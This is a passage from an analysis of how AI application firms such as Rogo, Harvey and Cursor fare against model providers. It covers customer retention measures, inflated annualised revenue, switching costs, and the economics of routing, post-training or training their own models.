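Finance is the clearest example. Rogo and Hebbia sell AI tools that do the work of junior bankers and analysts, and Anthropic sells Claude for the same work. The Information's *Rogo, Hebbia Revenue Rises as Claude Finance Threat Looms* reports that both start-ups' revenue grew in 2026 despite this competition. In February 2026, Rogo had 150 institutional customers and more than 25,000 users. By August, it had over 300 institutions and 40,000 users, according to 硅基观察Pro's *3个月估值翻2倍！这家AI金融独角兽，要抢华尔街分析师“饭碗”了* ("Valuation triples in three months: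 the AI finance unicorn after Wall Street analysts' jobs").

Rogo looks easy to replace because it rents models from OpenAI and Anthropic, takes financial data from Capital IQ and PitchBook, and delivers its work in Microsoft's Excel and PowerPoint. 硅基观察Pro attributes its growth to work that few software companies like doing. Rogo spent about two years on security certificates, audit records and controls that keep confidential information about one deal away from people working on another. It also sends former bankers and engineers into clients' offices. The investment bank Baird took about 600 seats, and 95% of them were in use a few months later.

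Rogo's co-founder Gabe Stengel told the podcast *Invest Like The Best* that OpenAI and Anthropic would never want to run data rooms, the secure sites where companies exchange documents during a takeover. He thinks the many small markets in finance could bring in $5 billion of revenue, which he compared to a penny on the pavement for a company trying to grow from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This is a founder's sales pitch, and it covers only part of Rogo's business. The providers do want junior bankers' work, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want the Junior Banker's 2 a.m. Shift* (2026). Spreadsheets and presentations are general tasks, and a bank could buy tools for them from a provider while using Rogo or another company for the data room.

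The evidence from law is similar. *Legora is reportedly chasing a $10bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Legora, a Stockholm company that competes with Harvey, was seeking money in August at a valuation above $10 billion, about double the $5.6 billion of that spring. A valuation under negotiation reflects what investors hope for, and Harvey's investors were similarly hopeful while its margin was collapsing. In coding, where providers compete hardest, The Information's *Inside Cognition's Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* describes surging revenue at Cognition and several other application firms, though its headline indicates that Cognition was also spending cash quickly.

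Growing revenue shows that a firm can keep selling after a provider enters its market, at least at first. It is weaker evidence that the firm is competing successfully. In a market that triples, a firm can double its sales and still lose a third of its share, and it can increase sales by pricing below cost.

Providers also give up on products. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, its video app, six months after launch, because downloads were falling and the app used a lot of computing power. In May Google closed Project Mariner, an experimental agent that operated a web browser, and moved its functions into larger products. An application firm with enough cash may outlast a provider's experiment, but this is harder when the provider moves the function into its main product, as Google did with Mariner.

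### Signs that entry is likely

A large, general market is the clearest sign that the provider will sell the same product, because the provider has to recover the cost of building it. Suppose it puts 50 people on the product at $20,000 a month each, or $1 million a month. To cover that, it needs about 44,000 customers from outside its own client base at a price of $40, or 400,000 at $20. There are easily enough programmers and office workers to reach those numbers. The example firm's 10,000 customers are too few, unless its product is one feature of something the provider could sell much more widely.

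Another sign is demand that the provider can see in its API traffic. 祝 points out that providers can tell from this traffic which uses are growing, and that they know what their next model will do before their clients do. A provider doesn't need to read anyone's requests to notice that several coding companies are among its biggest accounts. The example firm's account is probably large enough to notice too. Splitting its traffic between two providers would make it less conspicuous to each.

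A model provider can also enter a market more easily when the product needs little from the customer beyond a request, as with marketing copy. Reviewing a merger requires confidential documents, which a bank won't hand over without controls that its regulator accepts. Guo argues that licences and liability also make entry harder.

| Product | Large, general market | Demand visible to the provider | Needs records, licences or liability | What happened |
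|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jasper | Yes | Yes | No | Lost its main selling point and moved to large companies |
| Cursor | Yes | Yes | Little | Kept growing, with a squeezed margin, until SpaceX bought it |
| Devv | Yes | Yes | No | Stopped expanding |
| Chinese office agents | Yes | Yes, from public demand | Little | Most start-up projects closed or changed direction |
| Rogo | Partly | Yes | Yes | Anthropic entered, and revenue still rose |

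Anthropic's entry into finance shows that the need for records and licences doesn't keep providers out altogether, though in these cases it seems to have limited how much business they could take. The table includes no markets that providers considered but didn't enter, so it can't be used to estimate the probability of entry. It also covers only the first year or two, and providers are hiring engineers who could do the work that protects Rogo.

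If the example firm sells contract review, some parts of its product would be easier for the provider to copy than others. Any good chatbot can try to find a termination clause in an uploaded file, so the provider could offer this to millions of people who have never hired a lawyer. Comparing the clause with an office's past contracts, recording who approved the change and accepting some of the blame for mistakes would be harder to copy. If most of the 500 questions a customer asks each month are simple ones like finding a clause, the firm should set its prices on the assumption that the provider will answer them within its $20 product.

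## Checking whether customers and their revenue stay

If the provider starts answering simple contract questions as part of a $20 subscription, the example firm's 10,000 customers could switch to a cheaper service. The firm's accounts show what customers paid last month, but not how many were already paying a year ago. An outsider has to ask for that number separately, and a firm can give several correct answers that sound alike but mean different things.

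### Counting customers and counting money

Monthly churn is the share of customers at the start of a month who cancel during it. Customer retention is the share of a group of customers who still pay after a set period, usually a year. Small monthly losses add up over a year. An investor offered as a sign of dependable revenue that 95% of the people who pay for typical business software one month pay again the next. If that rate stayed constant, 54% (0.95¹²) would remain after a year.

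Revenue retention compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year ago, leaving out new customers. Gross revenue retention subtracts cancellations and spending cuts, so it can't exceed 100%. Net revenue retention also counts spending increases, which can push it above 100%. Suppose a fifth of the example firm's customers leave during a year and the other 8,000 increase their spending by half, to $150 a month. The group's monthly revenue rises from $1 million to $1.2 million. Customer retention and gross revenue retention are both 80%, and net revenue retention is 120%.

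If the same thing happened five years in a row, 3,277 customers would remain, each paying about $759 a month, so losing one would reduce revenue far more than it does now. Net revenue retention can also hide a fall in profit. If the extra $50 pays for tokens that the firm resells at cost, the firm still makes $40 on each remaining customer, and monthly gross profit falls from $400,000 to $320,000.

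*The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore and Zhao, 2025) uses data from a panel of card users to track American customers of one leading AI app-building product. Their total spending stayed at or above its starting level for several months after they signed up, even counting those who quit. But Moore and Zhao work for a16z, do not name the product, and cover only its customers' first months.

### Paying customers who are only trying the product

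Many people subscribe to AI products only to try them. In *Retention Is All You Need*, another a16z article, Rodriguez and Immerman (2025) call them "AI tourists" and propose measuring retention from month 3, when most of them have left. Their test divides a group's revenue in month 12 by its revenue in month 3. If 1,000 people subscribe at the same price, and 400 still pay in month 3 and 360 in month 12, the test gives 90%, while retention from the start is 36%.

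The 90% is a fair guide to how long the remaining customers will stay, but it leaves out 600 people the firm paid to win. Rodriguez and Immerman therefore also divide the cost of winning customers by the number left in month 3. At $100 per new subscriber, each one who stayed cost $250.

Simple arithmetic can reveal a burst of trials even when a firm won't share these figures. If one in ten of the example firm's 15,000 monthly trial users subscribes, it gains 1,500 customers a month. If its total stays at 10,000, it must also lose 1,500 a month. That is 15% monthly churn, which leaves about 14% of any group of customers after a year.

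### How one good week becomes a year's revenue

Annualised revenue is misleading when it is based on an unusual period. The investor who spoke to 祝 had seen founders annualise one-off payments, a month's takings from annual plans, or their best day or week of the year. Each would affect the example firm's figure as follows.

| What the firm multiplies | Calculation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|
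| An ordinary month | $1,000,000 × 12 | $12.0 million |
| A month with a one-off $200,000 set-up project | $1,200,000 × 12 | $14.4 million |
| A launch week | $350,000 × 52 | $18.2 million |
| A month when 500 customers pay a year in advance | $1,550,000 × 12 | $18.6 million |
| The best day of the year | $80,000 × 365 | $29.2 million |

Even a careful calculation can include revenue that won't recur. In *The AI churn wave*, a study for the subscription-analytics company ChartMogul, Poyar describes contracts that let customers leave after three months, as 70% to 80% of them do. A firm that reported $10 million of such contracts would keep $2 million to $3 million. Poyar suggests counting revenue as serious only once a customer has paid at least $250, a threshold the example firm's customers would reach in their third month. A list of the past twelve months' revenue, with prepaid fees spread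 over the months they cover, would expose every trick in the table.

### AI products against ordinary software

Poyar compared 2025 data for about 200 AI companies, 2,700 business software companies and 600 consumer software companies, all with at least $250,000 of annualised revenue. The median AI company had net revenue retention of 48%, about the same as consumer software (49%) and far below business software (82%). Retention varied widely with price.

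| Monthly price of the AI product | Gross revenue retention | Net revenue retention |
|---|---|---|
| Over $250 | 70% | 85% |
| $50 to $249 | 45% | 61% |
| Under $50 | 23% | 32% |

The most expensive AI products kept revenue about as well as ordinary business software. The example firm, at $100, falls in the middle price band. At that band's 61% retention, it would have to replace $4.7 million of its $12 million annualised revenue every year to avoid shrinking. The price bands divide a small sample, though, and median gross retention among AI companies rose from 27% in January to 40% in September, perhaps because customers who were only trying the products had left.

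Phone apps show a similar gap. RevenueCat, which handles subscriptions for app makers, followed more than 50 million paid subscriptions to 3,519 AI apps for a year after they began, between July 2024 and June 2025. Customers renewed 21.1% of annual plans, against 30.7% for other apps. Yet AI apps turned more of their free trials into paid subscriptions, 8.5% against 5.6%, according to E-Commerce Times' *AI Apps Generate Revenue but Struggle With Retention*.

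Most of the difference in retention between the best AI apps and the rest arises at the first renewal. On monthly plans, 57.9% of subscribers to the best-retaining 30% of apps renewed the first time, against 30.2% for the worst 30%. RevenueCat notes that the best group matched the 30.7% benchmark for annual plans. But that compares the top AI apps with ordinary apps overall, so it shows that good retention is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

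Other evidence is more favorable to AI firms. High Alpha's *Does It Pay to Be AI-Native?* found identical median retention at companies built around AI and at older software companies that had added it. Retention is also falling at ordinary software companies. The SaaS CFO's *Your 88% GRR Benchmark Is Gone. The New Median Is 84%* reports that median gross revenue retention among private business-software firms fell from 88% to 84% in 2025. That 84% is higher than the net retention of Poyar's business-software group. Net retention can't be lower than gross retention for the same firms, so the two samples must differ, and comparisons are safer within one dataset than between two.

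Model providers lose customers as well. OpenAI and Anthropic each lost about 4% of their business customers in January 2026, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, which uses payments by Ramp's business customers. At a constant 4% a month, 61% would remain after a year. But by spring, 52% of businesses paying for either provider paid for both, up from about 40% in January, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026).

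The longest record for consumer products is a16z's list of the 50 most visited AI websites. Only 14 companies appeared in all five editions between September 2023 and August 2025. Moore and Zhao count seven of the 14 as users of other companies' models, so renting did not rule out lasting popularity. They don't say how many of the companies that dropped out were renters, so we can't tell from the list whether renting made it harder to stay popular. The list also ranks sites by visits, not payments, and a firm can lose its place while still growing.

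Olivia Moore of a16z told Tech Brew (2025) that the AI products that lasted either came from a famous AI lab or dominated one use, as ElevenLabs, which a16z backs, does with generated voices. But a company can lose its lead in one use. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026) reports that Midjourney, an image generator, fell from the top ten in 2023 to 46th by January 2026, after ChatGPT and Gemini had improved at making images. That edition also admitted older products with AI features, such as Canva, which made it harder to rank highly.

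### Five reasons customers might stay

Founders often say that the data customers store in a product keeps them from leaving. Moore says the same of chatbots, because a model that knows more about a user gives better answers. ChatGPT and Gemini have the best retention among paid consumer AI products in America, but they are also the best known and among the most capable, so stored data may have little to do with their retention. About a fifth of ChatGPT's weekly web users also use Gemini that week. Stored data probably does more to keep customers when the supplier holds the only working copy, as Snowflake often does. An AI product for lawyers usually holds copies of files that the office also keeps elsewhere.

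The claim that links to other software keep customers from leaving has slightly better support. Moore expects switching costs to "rise dramatically" once a user has connected an assistant to a calendar, email and customer records. Ramp observes that replacing an AI model is much less trouble than replacing the system that holds a company's customer or staff records, which suggests that deep links do matter in older software. But the common links are easy to find elsewhere. In early 2026, ChatGPT and Claude shared 41 connected apps, including Gmail, Slack and Google Calendar. A firm gains more from a link to an obscure system that its rivals don't support.

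Regulatory approval and liability keep unapproved rivals out, at least for a time. In the Sacra interview *Director of Innovation at large law firm on why firms adopt*, Asplund describes the security reviews an AI product must pass before a law firm uses it. Passing gives a supplier a head start over newcomers, but no advantage over competitors that have passed the same review. The case for liability rests mostly on Guo's plausible argument that clients want somebody to sue. An outsider should still check the contract, because a supplier that limits its liability to a few months' fees has accepted very little of the risk.

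Sales reach mostly helps established companies. Okta, which manages employees' logins, found that Anthropic had fewer than half as many business accounts as Microsoft 365 and less than a tenth as many monthly users. Ramp notes that Google and Microsoft can include AI in office software that companies already buy. Reach better explains which products companies try than which ones they keep. Still, Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor each added more new accounts than any older company in Okta's data.

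Habit has the best data of any reason customers stay, but the data is hard to interpret. Among the best-retaining apps in RevenueCat's data, the renewal rate on monthly plans rose from 57.9% at the first renewal to 79.5% by the third month. Some of that increase comes from habit, and some from the least satisfied customers leaving first. Programmers who used Cursor all day still moved to Claude Code when they came to prefer it. Habit may keep customers from switching to an equally good product, but it doesn't seem to stop them from switching to a better one.

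### What a law firm would have to redo

Legal AI customers should be relatively likely to stay, because the work involves confidential records, professional rules and expensive contracts. The legal AI company Harvey charged about $1,200 per lawyer per month in 2025, on twelve-month contracts for at least 20 or so lawyers, according to Sacra's *Harvey at $75M ARR*. The smallest contract therefore came to about $288,000.

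A law firm replacing Harvey would have to review the new supplier's security, reconnect its own document systems, and rebuild the controls that keep one client's matters apart from another's. Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Harvey's strategic evolution* argues that Harvey got into firms because it invested early in such controls, though Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins, who wrote it, say they have not used the product. Lawyers would also have to reload their documents and rebuild their agents. Deutscher (2026), in *Harvey raises $550M more to develop AI tools for legal teams*, describes a store that holds up to 100,000 documents. In March customers had more than 25,000 custom agents, according to PYMNTS's *Harvey Targets $15.5 Billion Valuation as Revenue Surges Past $350 Million* (2026), or about 19 for each of the 1,300 customers at the time. The work would take most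 firms weeks.

Switching away from Harvey will take more work if its planned Memory feature succeeds. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Hits $190m ARR + Building ‘Memory’ Personalisation* (2026) says the feature will carry matter details, precedents and lawyers' preferences from one task to the next. Unlike the documents, this stored information would exist only in Harvey.

But law firms have already shown they will switch. McGuireWoods tested CoCounsel, a legal assistant that Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, for a year in 2023. Law360's *CoCounsel Loses Some Early Adopters As Competition Grows* reports that the firm then signed a one-year contract because it wanted more time to test. By 2025 its innovation chief thought newer tools such as Harvey and Legora had overtaken the market, and that September Harvey (2025) listed McGuireWoods among its new customers. A paid annual contract and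 the backing of one of the biggest names in legal publishing were not enough for CoCounsel to keep the firm.

### What Harvey's growth can prove so far

Harvey's annualised revenue grew from $100 million in August 2025 to more than $400 million by September 2026, when its customers included 80 of the 100 largest American law firms, according to Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*. This is good evidence that lawyers will pay for an application built largely on rented models, but much weaker evidence that they will keep paying.

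Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Harvey closes a $550M round at a $15.6bn valuation* that Harvey had 1,300 customers in March and more than 3,000 in September, and considers paying customers better evidence than early pilots. But at least 1,700 of the September customers had joined in the previous six months, so if they signed for a year, more than half of Harvey's customers have yet to face a renewal. A paid contract can also be a pilot, as McGuireWoods' year with CoCounsel was.

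Harvey reported 98% gross and 167% net revenue retention in September 2025. Even if net retention had stayed at 167% for the following year, the customers who were paying $100 million in August 2025 would have been paying $167 million in August 2026, less than half of Harvey's $350 million total that month. The rest would have come from customers in their first year. Harvey also said that clients were using 77% of the seats they paid for. If every client dropped its idle seats at renewal, gross retention would fall to about 77% even if no client left.

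The innovation director whom Asplund interviewed said that law firms pick Harvey over Legora mainly because clients ask for it by name, and less because it is better. Such demand can last for years, but clients may also start asking for another product. Many firms hold contracts with both companies and move licences between lawyers as projects change, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world*. These firms could drop Harvey by doing little more than letting its contract lapse, because they already have the replacement installed.

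The most encouraging evidence is how often people use Harvey. Its chief executive, Winston Weinberg, says in Sourcery's *$11B Harvey Hits $300M ARR & 13 Trillion Tokens* that 51% to 52% of its monthly users opened the product on an average day in June 2026, up from about 36% at the start of the year. Rodriguez and Immerman advise tracking use this way when annual contracts keep customers from leaving. The same surge in use also drove Harvey's margin below zero.

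### If agents make switching cheap

Weinberg himself says that older companies' technology has limited value because a strong team can now rebuild it faster than ever. If so, customers' AI agents should also be able to copy documents, rebuild templates and reconnect systems, which would remove most of the effort that keeps customers from switching.

The law office with ten seats that pays the example firm $1,000 a month would save $800 a month by moving to the provider's $20-a-seat product. The move might take 100 hours of staff time, 60 for transferring files, templates and links and 40 for reviewing security and checking that the new product catches the same clauses. At $100 an hour, that would cost $10,000 and take 12.5 months to earn back, so a busy office might not bother. If an agent does the first 60 hours of work for almost nothing, the cost falls to $4,000 and the office earns it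 back in five months.

The reply is that people are reluctant to hand over the remaining 40 hours, and that customers have so far been slow to leave ordinary software. In *Why AI Isn't Killing SaaS Yet* (Farley, Wiethe and Kharazian, 2026), Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, argues from spending data that many older software companies may be more resilient than people expect. A fall in median gross retention from 88% to 84% is a real loss, but most revenue stayed. Those figures are for 2025, however, and agents have improved a great deal since. The objection seems right about files and links but wrong about approval and trust, so the example firm would be unwise to rely on stored contracts to keep its customers.

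## Deciding when to replace rented models with one's own

The example firm cannot count on stored contracts to keep its customers, so its answers have to be better or cheaper than those in the provider's $20 product. Both are difficult while the provider also supplies the model. Using a different model for some or all of the work can cut costs and let the firm keep selling if it loses access to the provider's model. Palazzolo reports in *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown* that developers who had built on Fable 5 before its withdrawal became more interested in models that a government would find harder to take away.

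A firm has four options, from least to most expensive: route requests among rented models, run an open-weight model unchanged, post-train one for its own tasks, or train a model from scratch.

### Routing, and open-weight models as they come

Routing requires no training. The simplest routers follow fixed rules, and others use a small model to judge how hard a request is. Tunguz mentions Jev, a model built for such decisions, which costs 4 cents per million input tokens. At that price, reading the lawyer's 20,000-token contract costs less than a tenth of a cent, compared with ten cents to answer her question with the frontier model.

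A firm can also try the cheap model first, check its answer and send only the failures to the frontier model. If the models cost 50 cents and $5 per million tokens and a fifth of answers fail the check, the average cost is 0.50 + 0.2 × 5, or $1.50 per million tokens. If checking costs almost nothing, this saves money as long as fewer than nine in ten answers fail. Wrong answers that pass the check are a harder problem. If the cheap model misses a termination clause, for example, its answer reads like a correct answer about a contract without one.

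The next option is to use an open-weight model unmodified. A hosting company can run it and charge by the token, or the firm can run it on rented machines. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Pinterest now spends $8 on work that used to cost $100 on a closed frontier model. The phone company AT&T cut its AI bill by 56% and measured a 2% fall in quality. AT&T's programmers still use the best closed models to write code, but use open ones for easier work such as summarising code.

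Open-weight models already do much of the routine work that developers send through Vercel, a company whose gateway connects software to many models. Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* that they handled 56% of the gateway's tokens in August but accounted for 14% of the spending. The average token from a closed model therefore cost about eight times as much. Some of that gap exists because closed models are given harder work, so a firm that moved everything to open weights should not expect to save seven-eighths of its bill.

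Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, isn't especially cheap. Its developer, the Chinese AI company Moonshot, charges $2 for input and $10 for output (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model. Other hosts can now undercut Moonshot because the weights are public. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models set the price for everyone without having to win much of the market. If so, even a firm that only rents closed models benefits from them.

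### What post-training involves

A base model has already learned language, law and programming from an enormous amount of text, and post-training changes how it behaves on particular tasks. The best-documented case among application firms is Tenet, which Harvey built on Kimi K3, Moonshot's previous model, and described in its *Tenet Research Preview*.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and adjusting all of them would be very expensive. Harvey used a common shortcut called LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a much smaller set added alongside them. A model stores its parameters in large grids. For an example grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, LoRA adds two strips of 4,096 by 64, the width Harvey chose. The strips hold about 524,000 numbers, or 3% of the grid's 16.8 million, and multiplying them together gives a correction to the whole grid.

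Harvey trained the model on about 1,750 practice tasks. Each had an instruction of around 50 words, written like a request from a law firm partner, and a folder of documents to search. Each also had a list of what a good answer must contain, with 50 items on average. A second model, Kimi 2.6, marked every attempt against the list. The score combined the share of items met with the number of legal issues solved, plus a bonus for meeting every item.

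The model made eight attempts at each task, and training compared them with one another:

advantage = (attempt's score − average of the eight) ÷ spread of the eight scores

If four attempts score 0.5 and four score 0.7, the average is 0.6 and the spread is 0.1, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Training then makes the choices in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from the task, so the tasks can't be too easy or too hard for it. Harvey also gave a small advantage to shorter work, because a model that reaches the same answer in fewer tokens costs less to run.

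The training used about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months. That is 216,000 chip-hours, or roughly $1.1 million at an assumed $5 per chip-hour. The practice tasks may have cost as much. If a lawyer takes four hours at $150 an hour to write one task and its marking list, 1,750 tasks cost $1.05 million.

Harvey used no customer data for Tenet, although founders often describe such data as the advantage that post-training will bring out. It hired lawyers, some through the firms Mercor and Snorkel, to invent disputes and grade the model's reasoning, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. A competitor with enough money could do the same. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Trains Open Source Models To Encode Law Firm Workflows* (2026) reports that Harvey is also running trials with law firms to train open models on how each firm handles complex work for long-standing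 clients. A rival would find such a model much harder to copy, but Harvey says it wants law firms to own these models, in which case much of the advantage would belong to its customers.

The example firm receives 5 million questions a month and could turn some of them into practice tasks if its clients agreed. The stored answers came from a rented model, and the big providers' terms generally forbid customers to train competing models on their output. The firm would need lawyers to write the marking lists.

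### What Harvey's tests measured

A firm tests a post-trained model on tasks kept out of its training. Harvey used its own Legal Agent Benchmark, whose strictest measure counts a task as passed only if the work meets every grading criterion. Tenet passed 19.7% of the tasks and plain Kimi K3 passed 10.8%, according to Fireworks, the hosting company that trained Tenet with Harvey. Tenet came second among the models tested.

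Three other results are less impressive than they look. On contract work the pass rate rose from 9.3% to 11.3%, a relative gain often reported as a 20% improvement. The test had 50 tasks, so the gain is about one more task passed.

Tenet scored 74.0% on Mercor's corporate law test, compared with the 58.8% Mercor had published for Kimi K3. But Harvey ran Tenet in its own harness, the software that supplies a model with instructions and tools, and plain Kimi K3 scored 67.5% in that harness. The harness therefore accounts for 8.7 points of the gain and the training for about 6.5. Tenet gained a similar 6.2 points on a contract negotiation test that used the test maker's own software, so the training probably added about six points on unfamiliar legal work.

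Tenet also costs more to run than the model it came from, at $5.92 per benchmark task against $5.62 for plain Kimi K3. Its cost per fully passed task is lower, at about $30 against $52, but a firm that only wants a smaller bill could get most of the saving by using the open-weight model unchanged.

Harvey's narrower models produced larger savings. One fills in tables from up to 10,000 documents at a time, and Harvey says it beat the strongest alternatives on answers and citations at about a tenth of the cost. Another learned the contents of a synthetic law firm's files and cut the cost of each search by 90% while staying competitive with frontier models. These tasks are repetitive, and a reviewer can check each result against a document. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also predicts that open models will spread fastest in repetitive automation.

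The example firm should compare the rented model, the plain open-weight model and the post-trained one in the same software and on the same held-back contracts. Otherwise it may pay for a training run when it only needed better instructions.

### Working out the break-even

Suppose the example firm post-trains an open-weight model and can serve it for $1.50 per million tokens. It also pays $350,000 a month however much its customers use. That would cover a training run the size of Tenet's every six months ($180,000 a month), five engineers ($100,000), and practice tasks that stay useful for 15 months ($70,000). Owning costs the same as renting when

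millions of tokens a month = fixed monthly cost ÷ (rented price − cost of serving)

At a rented price of $5 per million tokens, the break-even volume is $350,000 ÷ $3.50, or 100,000 million tokens a month, which is what the firm's 10,000 customers use now. The firm would spend $500,000 a month whether it rented a model or ran its own, and its margin would stay at 40%, so it would take on a research team for no financial gain.

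Owning a model becomes more attractive if token use triples, as in the bad year described earlier, but a one-third fall in the rented price raises the break-even point to about 191 billion tokens. The table shows the firm's margin at 300 billion tokens, with revenue still at $1 million. Routing means sending the easiest 60% of tokens to a rented model at 50 cents per million.

| Arrangement | Monthly model cost | Gross margin | Margin if the fixed cost is booked as research |
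|---|---|---|---|
| Rent the frontier model for everything | $1,000,000 | −10% | −10% |
| Own model for everything | $800,000 | 10% | 45% |
| Own model for four-fifths, frontier model for the rest | $910,000 | −1% | 34% |
| Routing, with the frontier model for hard work | $490,000 | 41% | 41% |
| Routing, with the firm's own model for hard work | $620,000 | 28% | 63% |

Owning a model beats renting one by 20 points, but that advantage shrinks by more than half if a fifth of the tokens still need the frontier model. Routing does better than any arrangement that includes the firm's own model, and would continue to do so until the firm used about 477 billion tokens a month, nearly five times its current use.

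The last column reverses the order because a firm that owns its model can record salaries and training runs as research, which gross margin excludes. It may therefore report a 63% gross margin while a firm that only routes requests reports 41%, even though the second firm keeps $130,000 a month more. A comparison of a firm before and after it built a model should include these fixed costs.

Two of the assumptions favor owning. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and the weights of its successor in November, and a firm that followed every such release would need a new training run about every three months. That would raise the fixed cost to $530,000 and turn the 10% margin into −8%. The $1.50 serving cost also depends on keeping the machines busy, and lawyers mostly work in office hours. If idle time doubled that cost to $3, the margin would be −35%, worse than renting. Paying a host by the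 token avoids that risk, though the host will charge for taking it. But serving costs may fall along with rented prices. At $1 per million, owning would give a 25% margin, which is still below routing.

Deutscher gives the usual argument for owning a model, that running one normally costs much more than training it. That is true of large firms, but the example firm would spend more on serving than on its fixed costs only above 233 billion tokens a month.

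### Firms that have switched

Harvey's gross margin recovered from −50% only after it had released Tenet and made other changes to how it uses AI, and those other changes may have mattered more. Harvey called Tenet a research preview and wrote that it was still adding computing capacity to bring its research into production. Its co-founder Gabe Pereyra told The Next Web that Harvey already sends each task to whichever model suits it. The recovery is therefore decent evidence that mixing models helps margins, but only weak evidence that post-training alone can rescue them.

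According to Constantin, Anthropic responded at an investor forum with a slide about start-ups building their own models, in which it claimed that Harvey still needs Opus for its hardest tasks. Anthropic was defending its own revenue, but nothing Harvey has published contradicts the claim. It matters because, in the example in the third row of the table, a fifth of the work stays with the provider and costs $200,000 a month, and the firm remains exposed to the provider's prices and decisions on the work its customers value most.

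Sacra's *Harvey shifts to workflow orchestration* says Harvey scrapped an earlier custom legal model once general reasoning models outperformed it. Digital Watch's *Harvey adds Google and Anthropic AI* reports that in 2025 Harvey found Gemini good at drafting and OpenAI's o3 and Claude suited to pre-trial work, and chose to adapt several vendors' models instead of building its own. Harvey could end up scrapping Tenet too, but it would keep the practice tasks and marking lists, which it can use to train or test whatever model comes next.

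Cursor switched because its supplier had become a rival. 鲍 reports in *AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路* ("How the AI coding upstart Cursor got here") that on 5 January 2026 Cursor's chief executive told an urgent staff meeting that the company had to build its own models. It released Composer 2 in March and Composer 2.5 in May, both built on Kimi K2.5. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's researchers think a model has limited room in its parameters and works better and more cheaply if all of it goes to programming.

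*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* judges that Composer 2.5 rivals Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 for a fraction of the price. Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) lists the standard version at $0.50 for input and $2.50 for output, a tenth of the price of Opus. The faster version, which is the default when a programmer works with the model directly, costs $3 and $15, or 60% of the price of Opus. These are the prices Cursor charges customers, so they do not show what Cursor spends to run the model. Cursor's margin had turned slightly positive by April, partly because of Composer.

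Cursor then moved on to the most expensive option, training a model from scratch. 虎嗅网's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026) ("Cursor unveils a 1.5-trillion-parameter model and the Origin platform") reports that Cursor and SpaceX's AI business were doing this on more than 100,000 chips, over 600 times as many as Harvey used. At the same assumed $5 per chip-hour, one day of training would cost $12 million, the example firm's revenue for a year. Cursor got the chips by selling itself to SpaceX, and when the sale closed, Cursor (2026) gave access to SpaceX's computing as the main benefit. An application firm can realistically train a model from scratch only if someone else pays for it.

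Two other firms have moved part of the way. Decagon, which sells customer-service agents, handles 80% of customer queries with its own models. Their share of its model bill could be smaller, since the remaining queries would make up 56% of all tokens if each used five times as many. Abridge, whose software writes up doctors' conversations with patients, is building a clinical model on open weights from Nvidia, the American chip company. Constantin gives no margin for either firm, so these examples show that firms of this kind find the switch worth trying, but not yet that it pays.

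### What the owner depends on instead

Nobody can withdraw weights that a firm has already downloaded. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) describes how Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One use is a customer-support assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb has no contract with Alibaba that could end. But such a firm still needs newer models, and the strongest open weights come mostly from China.

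Those developers may stop releasing their best models for free. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, calls the free releases a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent and says "the monetization phase has begun". Moonshot already charges some users. Kimi K3's licence requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to models and have more than $20 million of revenue in 12 months. A company like Harvey would need legal advice on whether it counts as one. The example firm, with revenue of $12 million a year, is below the limit for now.

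American politicians could also end companies' use of Chinese models. The chairmen of the two committees compare these models with Huawei's network equipment, and *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) quotes their warning about risks that companies can no longer overlook. The comparison exaggerates how hard removal would be, since changing a base model means repeating a training run and its tests, while replacing Huawei's equipment meant sending engineers to thousands of sites. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban this summer and decided against one. Even so, Cursor's maker told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). A firm selling to banks or government offices should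 expect customers to ask which base model it uses.

American alternatives to Chinese open-weight models have improved. Meta released Muse Spark Open in October, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly sold closed model first matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177, so a firm that avoids Chinese weights falls about three months further behind.

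Other estimates of the gap are longer. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January, Mozilla estimates 4.4 months based on the length of task that models can finish, and experts cited in NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* put Chinese models six to twelve months behind. The gap also grows while a firm post-trains its model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. A two-month training run started that day would end in early January with a base 125 days behind. The post-training would then have to improve results on the firm's own tasks by more than four months of general progress would. That is plausible for filling in tables but doubtful for the most difficult legal work.

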